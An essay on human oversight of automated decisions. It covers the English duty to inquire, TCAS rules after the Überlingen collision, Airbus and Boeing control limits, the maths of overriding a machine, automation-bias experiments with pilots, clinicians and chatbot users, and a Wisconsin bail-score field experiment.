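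An official who is willing to disagree with a machine has little basis for doing so if its answer is all they know about the case. The second rule, the *Tameside* duty, requires officials to make reasonable inquiries before they decide. In 1976 an education minister ordered the newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, to carry out its predecessor's plan to abolish selective grammar schools. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers' help.

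The duty to inquire is not very demanding. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly for the public body to decide how far to inquire. A court steps in only if no reasonable body could have thought it knew enough. Judges expect more in some circumstances. According to Kumar-Banerjee (2026), in *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy*, a 2025 High Court judgment suggests a heavier duty when the Home Secretary detains a migrant who shows signs of severe mental illness.

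Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that officials who rely on AI should inquire into the tool as well as the case. (He is not the Aziz Huq who proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.) The more an official relies on a recommendation, the more she needs to know whether the tool is reliable and suitable for the purpose. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that the existing legal test is strict enough and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights. Samiul Huq thinks the existing test can be strict enough, because there can be cases where no rational official would decide without information about the tool's reliability. Craig has the stronger argument where many public bodies use the same untested tool, since a claimant would struggle to show that no reasonable body would have relied on it.

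Suppose a council's tool recommends refusing a family priority for housing. The housing officer can check whether the tool took account of a daughter's new diagnosis, but she doesn't have time to test the statistical model behind it. The council would have to test the tool on similar households, repeat the tests when the tool or the population changes, and tell its officers the results. The law firm Browne Jacobson warns in *AI in local decision making old duties new risks* that a council may struggle to defend its decisions if it cannot explain where the tool's key inputs come from.

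AI summaries are harder to override than AI recommendations. According to Doughty Street Chambers, the Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) concludes that the Home Office's use of these tools in deciding asylum claims is at significant risk of being unlawful, partly because officials who rely on AI summaries may overlook relevant material. An official can reject a recommendation he disagrees with, but if a summary leaves out the applicant's account of being tortured, he has nothing to override. He can guard against this by reading the full interview, but that takes the time the summary was meant to save.

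### The duty to follow the machine

Aviation law takes the opposite approach in one kind of emergency. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, known as TCAS or ACAS, that exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft. When two aircraft at cruising height are about 35 seconds from their closest approach, their systems coordinate opposite instructions, so one crew climbs and the other descends.

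On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a DHL Boeing 757 with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was alone and moving between two screens ten feet apart. Maintenance work had disabled the visual collision alert and the main telephone line. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the US aviation regulator, reconstructs the last 43 seconds:

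- 21:34:49: The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet.
- 21:34:56: TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew complies. The Tupolev's copilot objects, "It says 'climb'", and hears that the controller "is guiding us down".
- 21:35:03: The controller repeats his instruction. Ten seconds later he tells the crew that the other aircraft is on their right, although it is approaching from the left.
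- 21:35:19: The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent while the controller is busy at his other screen.
- 21:35:27: The Tupolev's copilot says again, "It says 'climb'".
- 21:35:32: The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. All 71 people die.

Both crews did what their airlines had taught them. The Tupolev's manual called controllers' instructions the most important tool and TCAS an additional one, while DHL's manual clearly told pilots to follow TCAS.

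The danger came from one crew following the controller while the other followed TCAS. The Tupolev was about 1,100 feet below its original height when it was hit, so it would probably have passed safely underneath if the Boeing had ignored TCAS and stayed level. The aircraft would also have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. Even a pilot with excellent judgement can't know what the other pilot is doing when she overrides the system, and the other pilot is relying on her to follow its instruction.

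Similarly conflicting instructions had nearly caused a much larger disaster in Japan 17 months earlier. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew kept descending after TCAS instructed them to climb and the other aircraft to descend. The pilots saw each other in time, but the 747's sudden dive seriously injured nine people.

German investigators recommended that TCAS take priority over controllers, and the law now requires this. The CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the British version of a rule shared with the EU, requires pilots to follow an advisory at once, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Until the pilot reports that the conflict is over, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path and is not responsible for keeping it away from others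 affected by the manoeuvre.

Pilots have very little room to disagree with an advisory. They may depart from it if following it would endanger the aircraft, for example if a climb would make it stall. Another rule, the CAA's *SERA.3201 General*, still keeps the captain responsible for taking whatever action will best avert a collision.

In Europe, seeing the other aircraft does not excuse a crew from following a collision-avoidance advisory, although EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, warns that some crews read their manuals as if it did. American guidance quoted in *Crew ignored TCAS RA* (2016), a discussion on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, is looser. A crew may decline an advisory if it has definitely seen the other aircraft and can keep clear, but it then becomes responsible for doing so. The European rule seems safer, because a pilot at night can easily be watching the wrong set of lights.

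Pilots do not always follow the rule. OPSGROUP, a network of flight crews and dispatchers, reports a 12-month Eurocontrol study in which crews flew only 38% of advisories correctly and 34% of aircraft moved in the wrong direction. Some of these deviations were probably clumsy flying rather than deliberate overrides.

The duty to follow TCAS is compatible with the human dominance principle only if the principle allows humans to have the final say over the system rather than over each decision. Human regulators have that say, because they chose the rule and can change it. A crew that applied "humans before machines" in the cockpit would do what the Tupolev's crew did and follow the controller instead of TCAS.

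### Airbus limits and Boeing's tradition

Regulators forbade pilots to override TCAS but left them physically able to do so. Aircraft designers can remove that ability too. On Airbus aircraft since the A320, which entered service in 1988, computers interpret the pilot's sidestick movements. In normal operation, they prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees, subjecting the aircraft to more than about 2.5 times the force of gravity, or raising the nose until the wings stall.

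Boeing also put computers between the pilot's controls and the wings of its 777, but kept its tradition of giving the pilot final authority. If she banks beyond about 35 degrees, the control wheel resists, but she can bank further by using more force. The resistance warns her strongly and makes an accidental override unlikely.

The Airbus design helps most when a pilot suddenly sees a mountain ahead. She can pull the stick all the way back and get nearly the steepest climb the aircraft can manage, without judging how close it is to stalling. Supporters of Boeing's approach often cite a China Airlines 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew pulled out of the dive at around five times the force of gravity, which bent the wings but saved nearly everyone from serious injury. A limit of 2.5 times gravity might have prevented that recovery. But the crew had let the aircraft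 roll out of control, and a limit on banking might have prevented the dive.

Fixed limits also depend on accurate sensors. In 2008 false data made the computers on a Qantas Airbus A330 push its nose down twice, injuring more than 100 people. The captain recalled that pulling back on the stick seemed to have no effect at first. When Airbus computers detect that sensors have failed, they drop some of the limits. This is sensible, but it means pilots have more freedom at times when their information is less reliable.

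Boeing departed from its own tradition with the 737 MAX. Software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor. Pulling back on the control column did not stop it, although this had interrupted similar automatic adjustments on earlier 737s. Pilots could disconnect MCAS with a pair of switches, but Boeing had left it out of their manual, and the crew in the first crash did not know it existed. That crash in 2018 and a second in 2019 killed 346 people in total.

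A fixed limit is easiest to defend when a machine can measure the danger reliably and going beyond the limit almost never helps. A hiring tool meets neither condition, because no sensor can establish that an applicant is unsuitable, and an employer may have good reasons to interview someone with a low score.

### When overriding pays

Where no rule settles the matter, a person who disagrees with a machine has to decide whether her disagreement is worth acting on. Suppose that a decision has two possible answers, that the machine is right with probability *m*, and that the human, judging alone, is right with probability *h*. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent, the machine alone is right with probability *m*(1 − *h*), and the human alone with probability *h*(1 − *m*). The chance that the machine is right when they disagree is therefore

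*m*(1 − *h*) / [*m*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *m*)]

With a machine that is right 90% of the time and a human who is right 80% of the time, 100 typical cases look like this:

| | Human right | Human wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Machine wrong | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The human and the machine disagree in 26 cases, and the machine is right in 18 of those, or 69%. The human has good judgement by most standards, but when she disagrees with this machine, she is more likely than the machine to be wrong.

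If she overrides the machine whenever they disagree, the final answer is always her own, so the pair is right 80% of the time. If she never overrides it, the final answer is always the machine's, so the pair is right 90% of the time. Always overriding therefore improves accuracy only if her accuracy, *h*, is greater than the machine's, *m*.

This result holds whether or not the errors of human and machine are independent. Cases in which both are right count equally towards both accuracies, so the difference comes entirely from cases in which only one is right. Whichever is more accurate overall must therefore be right in more of the disagreements. Correlation changes only the size of this advantage. Suppose the machine and the human tend to make errors in the same cases, so that of 100 cases both are right in 79, only the machine in 11, only the human in one, and neither in nine. Their accuracies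 are still 90% and 80%, but the machine is right in 11 of their 12 disagreements. If they are never wrong together, the machine is right in 20 of 30 disagreements, and this two-thirds share is the lowest possible at these accuracies.

Whether to override the machine depends on how much harm each mistake would do, as well as on who is more likely to be right. In the independent example, the machine is right in 18 disagreements for every eight in which the human is right. If wrongly following it does more than 2.25 times as much harm as wrongly overriding it, overriding is worthwhile even though the human is probably mistaken. A radiologist who sees a possible tumour on a scan that the software has cleared may be in this position, since an unnecessary second scan does far less harm than a missed cancer. To do this calculation properly, a hospital would need separate figures for scans that the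 software clears and scans that it marks.

A less accurate human can also improve accuracy if she can tell in which disagreements she is likely to be right. Suppose that in six of the 26 disagreements she has information that the machine lacks, and she is right in five of them. If she overrides only those six, she corrects five errors and adds one, so the pair gets 94 cases right, which is four more than the machine alone and many more than the human alone.

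### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl described this kind of knowledge in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula might give a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, based on facts such as his age and academic subject. If his doctor then mentions that he has just broken his leg, anyone sensible would abandon the formula.

The broken leg is a good reason to override the formula because it is easy to verify, the formula did not include it, and its effect on cinema-going is large and obvious. It is also rare, so data on past evenings would probably include too few broken legs to estimate their effect. A cold would be a much weaker reason. Plenty of people go to the cinema with a cold, and the formula's 90% already reflects evenings when people like the professor felt slightly unwell.

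Meehl worried that people would too often think they had found a "broken leg", a fact that justifies overriding a prediction. A hiring manager may reject the top-ranked applicant because of an eight-month gap in his employment history, thinking a machine would miss it. But if the tool already included employment dates and gave such gaps little weight because its data showed they hardly affect job performance, she is counting the gap twice and giving it more weight than the evidence supports. Before overriding the tool, she should find out whether it already accounts for what she noticed.

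An official can follow this caution and still obey the English rule that she may not refuse to listen to anything an applicant wants to tell her, as long as she hears every applicant and overrides only in a few cases. British Oxygen, for example, got a full hearing and still lost.

### A test for a justified override

In Crootof, Kaminski and Price's *Humans in the Loop* (2023), three American law professors criticise lawmakers for adding a human to an automated process without deciding what that person is for. Their list of possible roles separates correcting a machine's errors from adjusting its output to an unusual situation. An organisation can turn that distinction into a practical test by asking a reviewer to identify at least one of four grounds before she overrides:

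| Ground | Good reason | Poor reason |
|---|---|---|
| New facts | The applicant gained the required licence after the tool scored her | The applicant has a gap in her CV that the tool already considered |
| An input error | The tool read "12 years' experience" as "2 years" | The manager would have given experience more weight |
| Use outside the intended purpose | The employer is using a tool built for warehouse jobs to choose nurses | The tool is new to this office but has tested well on the same jobs elsewhere |
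| A value or legal question that the system does not address | The law requires adjustments for a disabled applicant | The manager prefers graduates of her old university |

These grounds call for different responses. After an input error, it is usually best to correct the entry and run the tool again, because the manager's own estimate may be worse than the corrected score. When an employer uses a tool outside its purpose, every output is suspect, so correcting one applicant's rank would not be enough. Sales warns that, under English law, an official who uses an output for a decision it was never meant to support may be taking an irrelevant consideration into account.

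The formula for disagreements doesn't apply to value and legal questions. If a tool predicts which applicants will stay longest, its accuracy is irrelevant to whether an employer should reject a pregnant woman because she is likely to take leave. Even if the prediction is correct, the rejection may be illegal, and the manager must override the tool. A manager who has a new fact normally has more latitude, and should weigh it by how much it changes the likely result. That test doesn't justify overriding the machine where safety depends on everyone following the same instruction, as with TCAS.

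An experienced radiologist may feel that a scan looks wrong without being able to explain why. Her hunch meets none of the four grounds, but it may reflect something she has learned from thousands of scans. If her record on similar scans is better than the software's, she should trust the hunch. If her record is worse, or nobody has measured it, the hunch is still a good reason to ask a colleague to read the scan without seeing her opinion or the software's. When there is no time for that, she should choose the option that would do the patient less harm if it turned out to be wrong.

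## Why people follow a machine that is wrong

A radiologist can consider overriding her software only if she notices a reason to disagree with it, and often she doesn't. When the software clears a scan that shows a problem, she may miss the problem too and sign the report. Psychologists have studied such lapses since computers took over much of the routine work in aircraft cockpits, and they usually attribute them to automation bias or automation complacency.

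### Automation bias and automation complacency

Automation bias means favouring a machine's output over other information. Automation complacency means checking a system less because it usually works. Suppose a scan shows a faint shadow that the software did not mark. If the radiologist sees the shadow but dismisses it because the software did not mark it, she shows automation bias. If she never sees it, because the software has been right all month and she now only glances at the scans it clears, she is complacent.

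Over-reliance is different from both, because it happens only when the machine is wrong. A radiologist who only glances at 50 healthy scans is as complacent as she will be when she misses a tumour, but nobody notices because she hasn't made a mistake yet. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses "automation bias" for any tendency to over-rely on an automated system. This definition is simpler, but it would also cover a doctor who distrusts the software and follows it only to save time.

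Complacency and automation bias overlap in practice. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a definition from aviation research in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This covers both complacency, where someone stops seeking information, and bias, where someone has the information but stops weighing it. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews the experiments on both and explains them with a single model of attention. People can look straight at a gauge that contradicts the machine without taking in the reading, and it is hard to say whether that is complacency or bias.

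### How checking fades

A radiologist might need three minutes to check a scan thoroughly but only ten seconds to accept her software's answer. If the software misses something on one scan in 100, she would spend nearly five extra hours on thorough checking for every miss she might find. Even a diligent radiologist may start checking less, because other patients need those hours too. But less checking can lead to worse decisions. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI that preselects job applicants, the quality of people's decisions depended on how intensively they verified the output.

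Her trust also grows with every right answer. If she began with no idea how good the software was, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that its next answer is wrong at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* right answers in a row. That is about 8% after ten right answers and 1% after 98. This works only if she knows that all those answers were right. Once she checks less, she catches fewer mistakes, and each one she misses looks like another success. A tumour that she and the software both missed may be found a year later in a different hospital, and she may never hear about it.

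People's judgements tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Someone who sees the software's answer first starts by asking whether it could be right, and can usually find something that supports it. Checking the answer more carefully may not help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told people that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always, then had them research its long answers online. People became more confident in the answers after the research, even when the answers were wrong.

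Her attention is also divided, because she has calls to take and colleagues to advise. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. Participants noticed only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. When a system is predictable, people turn their attention to other tasks and miss more of its failures.

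Finally, the radiologist may feel that she shares the job with the software. People in groups often do less because each expects someone else to act, an effect called diffusion of responsibility. The radiologist assumes that the company tested its software on difficult scans, while the company assumes that she will catch whatever the software misses.

### A flight simulator and an emergency robot

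Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flight task. Half of them had only the gauges. The other half also had a computer that monitored the gauges and recommended actions, and they knew that the computer was very reliable but not perfect, while the gauges were always right. When the computer failed to report a problem, the students using it responded to the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the gauges. When the computer recommended something that the gauges contradicted, the students using it followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

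Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) took the result as a warning about modern cockpits and their "seductively comforting displays". The experiment is less damning, because the researchers deliberately made the computer fail. But it does show that knowing about a better source of information was not enough to make people use it.

Professionals made errors similar to the students'. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 simulator study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, included a false engine-fire warning that the other instruments did not support. Every pilot who received it shut down the engine, although they had said they would not do so on such a warning alone. Afterwards, pilots often "remembered" supporting signs that had not been there, so many would sincerely have told an investigator that they had checked.

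The same study casts doubt on the idea that accountability makes people check more, because telling pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this link only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. In a 2000 experiment with students, however, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reduced errors by making participants accountable for their accuracy.

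In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested whether people would trust a robot in a simulated fire. The robot guided each of 26 participants to a meeting room. For half of them it performed badly on the way, for example by going into the wrong room first. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot when it pointed towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had come in through.

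The participants may not have believed in the fire. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered: the students may have been unusually trusting of technology, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to finish the experiment. These are good reasons not to predict from 26 people how a crowd would leave a burning hotel. But employees also follow software because they think their employer expects it, so an experiment with similar pressure is still useful evidence about work.

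### Forty clinicians and 200 knees

Medical experiments can measure over-reliance more precisely, because researchers can often establish the right diagnosis. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (2023), Wang, Ding and colleagues asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look for a torn ligament on MRI scans of 200 knees. Each clinician read all the scans twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI tool's diagnosis and once without, in random order.

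Average accuracy rose from 87.2% without the tool to 96.4% with it, but the clinicians still made 290 mistakes in 8,000 readings with it. In 132 of those mistakes (45.5%), the tool was wrong and the clinician had diagnosed the same scan correctly without it. The researchers attributed these mistakes to automation bias. They also counted 833 readings in which a right diagnosis from the tool corrected a clinician's mistake, more than six times the number in which it seemed to mislead one.

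It would be easy to misread 45.5% as the share of the tool's wrong diagnoses that clinicians accepted. The tool was wrong in about 9% of readings, which divide as follows:

| Clinician without the tool | Clinician shown the tool's wrong diagnosis | Share of all readings |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 5.3% |
| Right | Wrong | 1.7% |
| Wrong | Right | 0.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1.3% |

On the scans that the tool got wrong, clinicians were right 77% of the time without it and 67% of the time with it, so they still resisted most of its mistakes.

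In the third row, clinicians who had been wrong alone were right when the tool showed them a wrong diagnosis. A doubtful suggestion may have made some of them look again, but others probably read a difficult scan differently on another day. Such differences must also explain some of the 132 mistakes that the researchers attributed to automation bias. Subtracting the third row from the second leaves a net loss of 0.9% of readings, or roughly 70 extra mistakes. On that estimate, the tool's wrong diagnoses account for about a quarter of the mistakes rather than nearly half.

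The tool displayed its confidence in each diagnosis, and the clinicians were most vulnerable to its errors when that confidence was low, even though the researchers had told them not to depend on it then. The misleading diagnoses were concentrated where the stated confidence was only 25%, and in those cases the clinicians were less accurate with the tool than without it. When the researchers later interviewed 20 of the clinicians, one said that "the mistakes of the AI are obvious," and all 20 denied that the tool had misled them.

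Specialists were misled less often than non-specialists, but they also benefited less from the tool. Its wrong diagnoses misled each specialist on 1.6 scans on average and each non-specialist on 4.5. Its right diagnoses corrected each specialist on about four scans, compared with 36 for each non-specialist. A hospital that kept the tool from non-specialists because they were easier to mislead would lose eight corrections for every mistake it prevented.

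The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. These gaps include the help from right suggestions as well as the harm from wrong ones, and few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong on 30% of scans. Still, ten right suggestions were apparently enough to make many trained radiologists trust the system over their own judgment.

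### Chatbots and "cognitive surrender"

A chatbot can supply the reasoning as well as the answer. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over one defined task and keeps control of the rest. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) gives the example of a calculator, which does a student's arithmetic but leaves her to work out how to solve the problem. Pasting the whole question into a chatbot and copying the answer would be cognitive surrender.

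Shaw and Nave tested 1,372 people on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

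In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. They consulted it on about half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Access also raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half the chatbot's answers were wrong.

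The 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. The drop in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure. If the chatbot's wrong answers affected only the people who asked for them, accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points on the puzzles where people consulted it, which is still a large effect.

The experiments are weaker evidence for the theory that Shaw and Nave base on them. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive "System 1" and a slow, deliberate "System 2", and Shaw and Nave add AI as "System 3". Wharton Executive Education (2026), summarising the work for managers, reports their view that System 3 now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Three experiments with seven puzzles cannot establish that. The experiments also recorded people's answers but not their thinking,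 so someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing would look the same in the results as someone who copied the answer without reading.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied whether people admit that they cannot answer, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. Their five experiments asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. They chose questions that their chatbot nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% with it. In a repeat that used prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%.

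In the second experiment, when people could ask the AI, their confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale, while the share of questions they answered correctly fell from 28% to 10%. When they earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, people with access to the AI consulted it slightly less often and got 17% right, but they still almost never declined.

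In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, like the summary above search results. Without payment, people declined to answer 1% of the time, compared with 35% when they had no AI. For a person with the final say, this drop may be more serious than a wrong answer from the AI. A caseworker who knows she doesn't have the answer can ask a colleague or request another document, but she has little reason to do either once a plausible answer is on her screen.

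### When people reject a machine that is right

People also reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this tendency in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). They found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, some of them wrong, were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. Participants forgave the human's mistakes more readily.

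Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that ordinary people gave more weight to numerical advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. This is compatible with the finding that people avoid algorithms after seeing them fail, because Logg's participants had usually not seen the algorithm fail.

A visible error therefore makes people more likely to reject a machine, but only if the error seems relevant. In Georgia Tech's experiment, the robot's poor performance before the fire alarm did not stop anyone from following it, and only errors during the emergency made participants question it. Some still followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Yet in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that had made mistakes, according to the World Economic Forum's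 *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016). Perhaps smoke and alarms make people want instructions from anyone, or perhaps people assume that an emergency robot is better at handling emergencies than at finding a meeting room.

People also tend to accept algorithms for questions that seem factual or numerical, and to resist them for moral or personal ones. A hiring manager may accept a tool's count of years of experience without checking it, then ignore its prediction of who will get on with the team. She could be wrong both times, since software can misread dates and her own sense of who will fit in may be poor.

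Experts generally follow machines less than novices do. This protected the specialists in the knee and mammogram experiments, but it can also make experts less accurate. In Logg's research, professional forecasters gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than lay people did, which made their forecasts worse. The same question comes up in the next section with judges, who often depart from computer-generated risk scores.

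Heavy workloads make people more likely to rely on a machine, but time pressure alone may not. When Shaw and Nave gave people 30 seconds per puzzle, participants consulted the chatbot on 50% of puzzles, compared with 54% without a limit, and followed its wrong answers about as often. Typing a question takes time, so hurried people may have found it quicker to guess. A rank or diagnosis already on the screen takes no extra time to consult, so a busy manager or radiologist is more likely to rely on it.

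A system's stated confidence should help people decide whether to follow it, but the knee experiment shows that even a clear warning may not be enough. Language models make this decision harder because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, their invented facts often read as fluently and confidently as true ones, so readers cannot judge an answer by its tone.

None of these factors lets us predict one person's behavior with confidence. Parasuraman and Riley warned in 1997 that the factors interact and that people differ widely. Shaw and Nave's first experiment supports this warning. Among people who consulted the chatbot, those who scored one standard deviation higher on trust in AI had more than three times the odds of following a wrong answer.

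### Bias or sound policy?

Suppose a radiologist has used her software for a year, and it is wrong on about one in 100 of the scans it clears. Today she accepts its answer without a thorough check, and a patient's tumour goes unnoticed. The missed tumour does not prove automation bias, because trusting a usually reliable system can be reasonable even when the result is bad. For example, a driver who goes through a green light and hits a car that has run the red was not wrong to trust traffic lights.

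Her decision has to be judged as a policy, over all the scans she treats this way. If *e* is the chance that the software is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would catch the mistake, *H* the harm avoided by catching it and *c* the cost of checking, then a check is worthwhile when

*e* × *d* × *H* > *c*

assuming that checking never spoils a right answer. With *e* at 1% and *d* at 50%, the harm must be more than 200 times the cost of a check. If each check takes three minutes, catching a mistake must be worth more than ten hours of her time. A missed cancer easily meets that test, so skipping the check was a bad policy, whatever its psychological cause. A misfiled expense claim does not, and an accountant who accepts the same software error rate without checking may be managing her time well.

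The formula shows whether deferring is sensible, but not whether the person defers for sensible reasons. To learn that, researchers need to see whether she responds to evidence. Someone with a sound policy follows the machine less when its accuracy falls or the stakes rise, and stops following it when a better source contradicts it. She also gives its advice roughly the same weight as advice from a colleague with the same record. Someone with automation bias does these things too little or not at all.

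By this standard, Skitka's students provide good evidence of bias, because they followed the computer against gauges that they knew were always right. The clinicians reading knee scans provide some evidence too, since they did worse with the tool in cases where it reported low confidence, but they resisted most of its wrong diagnoses.

The film experiments are harder to interpret. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that deferring cannot have been sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants did not know that. Chatbots answer many questions about films correctly, and the newer models the researchers tried were often right about these ones. A participant who trusted the answer may have held a reasonable but false belief. People did somewhat better when payment gave them a reason to, but saving effort when nothing is at stake is not irrational either. Shaw and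 Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best choice when the system is statistically superior.

People who know little about a subject can find it hard to do better than simply deferring to the machine. Recchia and colleagues asked people to judge answers to specialist questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Reading the model's arguments for both possible answers helped people when it was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. Recchia's team also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot and people alone. They suggest that a simple policy of answering if you know and otherwise deferring may explain much of that success on factual questions.

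That policy works only if people can tell when they know the answer, and the film experiments suggest that seeing an AI's answer makes this harder. Participants could say "I don't know" at any time and often did without AI, but most felt sure when the AI showed them a wrong answer.

Always agreeing with a machine can make sense for the individual and still defeat the purpose of giving her the final say. If the software is better than a radiologist at reading scans, she may make the fewest errors by always agreeing with it. But if the hospital tells patients that a doctor independently checks every scan, they are getting one independent reading instead of the two they were promised. A single case cannot show that she always agrees, so the hospital would have to examine her decisions over many scans, including some on which it knows the software is wrong.

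## Whether human review makes decisions better

Most oversight laws assume that a person who checks a machine corrects more errors than she adds. Testing that assumption also requires examining a reviewer's decisions over many cases. In the earlier hypothetical example of 100 cases, the reviewer corrected three errors and added nine. Studies of real judges, hotline workers and doctors have had mixed results.

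Testing whether human review improves decisions requires comparing the machine alone with the machine plus a reviewer. Most studies instead compare a person alone with a person using the machine, which shows whether the machine helps the person but not whether the reviewer improves on the machine. A poor reviewer with an excellent tool may do far better than she would alone and still do worse than the tool would without her.

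### Bail in Wisconsin and Utah

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment on 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest there, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return to court or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers randomly selected the cases in which judges saw the recommendation.

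Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in about 76% of cases when the judges saw it and 70% when they did not. They demanded cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way, and their error rate did not change significantly.

An error here means releasing someone who then misbehaves, or demanding cash bail from someone who would have behaved if released on a signature. Nobody can observe unnecessary bail directly, because nobody knows what those people would have done. Randomisation gets round this. Let *q* be the share of all arrestees who would misbehave if released on a signature, *r* the share whom judges release and who do misbehave, and *b* the share who get cash bail. Then *q* − *r* is the share who get bail and would have misbehaved, so unnecessary bail is *b* − (*q* − *r*), and the total error rate is

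*r* + *b* − (*q* − *r*) = 2*r* + *b* − *q*

Nobody knows *q*, but random selection makes it the same on average with and without the score, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one error rate from the other.

This null result measures the effect of giving judges a score. The case for human review depends on whether judges improve on the score alone, and there the experiment is more favourable to them. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, and the researchers estimate that following it automatically would have produced more unnecessary bail than the judges did, especially for non-white arrestees. They could calculate only a range for the difference, because no court used the score alone to decide bail. Llama 3, an open language model since surpassed by newer ones, was also harsher than the judges when the researchers gave it the same facts.

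This way of counting errors favours leniency, however. Only 5% of arrestees went on to commit a violent crime, so when violence is the outcome, nearly every demand for cash bail counts as a mistake and the harsher decision-maker will almost always look worse. Someone who thinks a missed violent crime is far worse than unnecessary bail could reasonably object. The data clearly favour the judges on violent crime if unnecessary bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a missed crime. On missed court dates, they do so only if unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as failing to predict a missed date. The data did not clearly favour the score at any weighting the researchers tried. The researchers describe these results as interim, based on about 40% of the cases in the trial.

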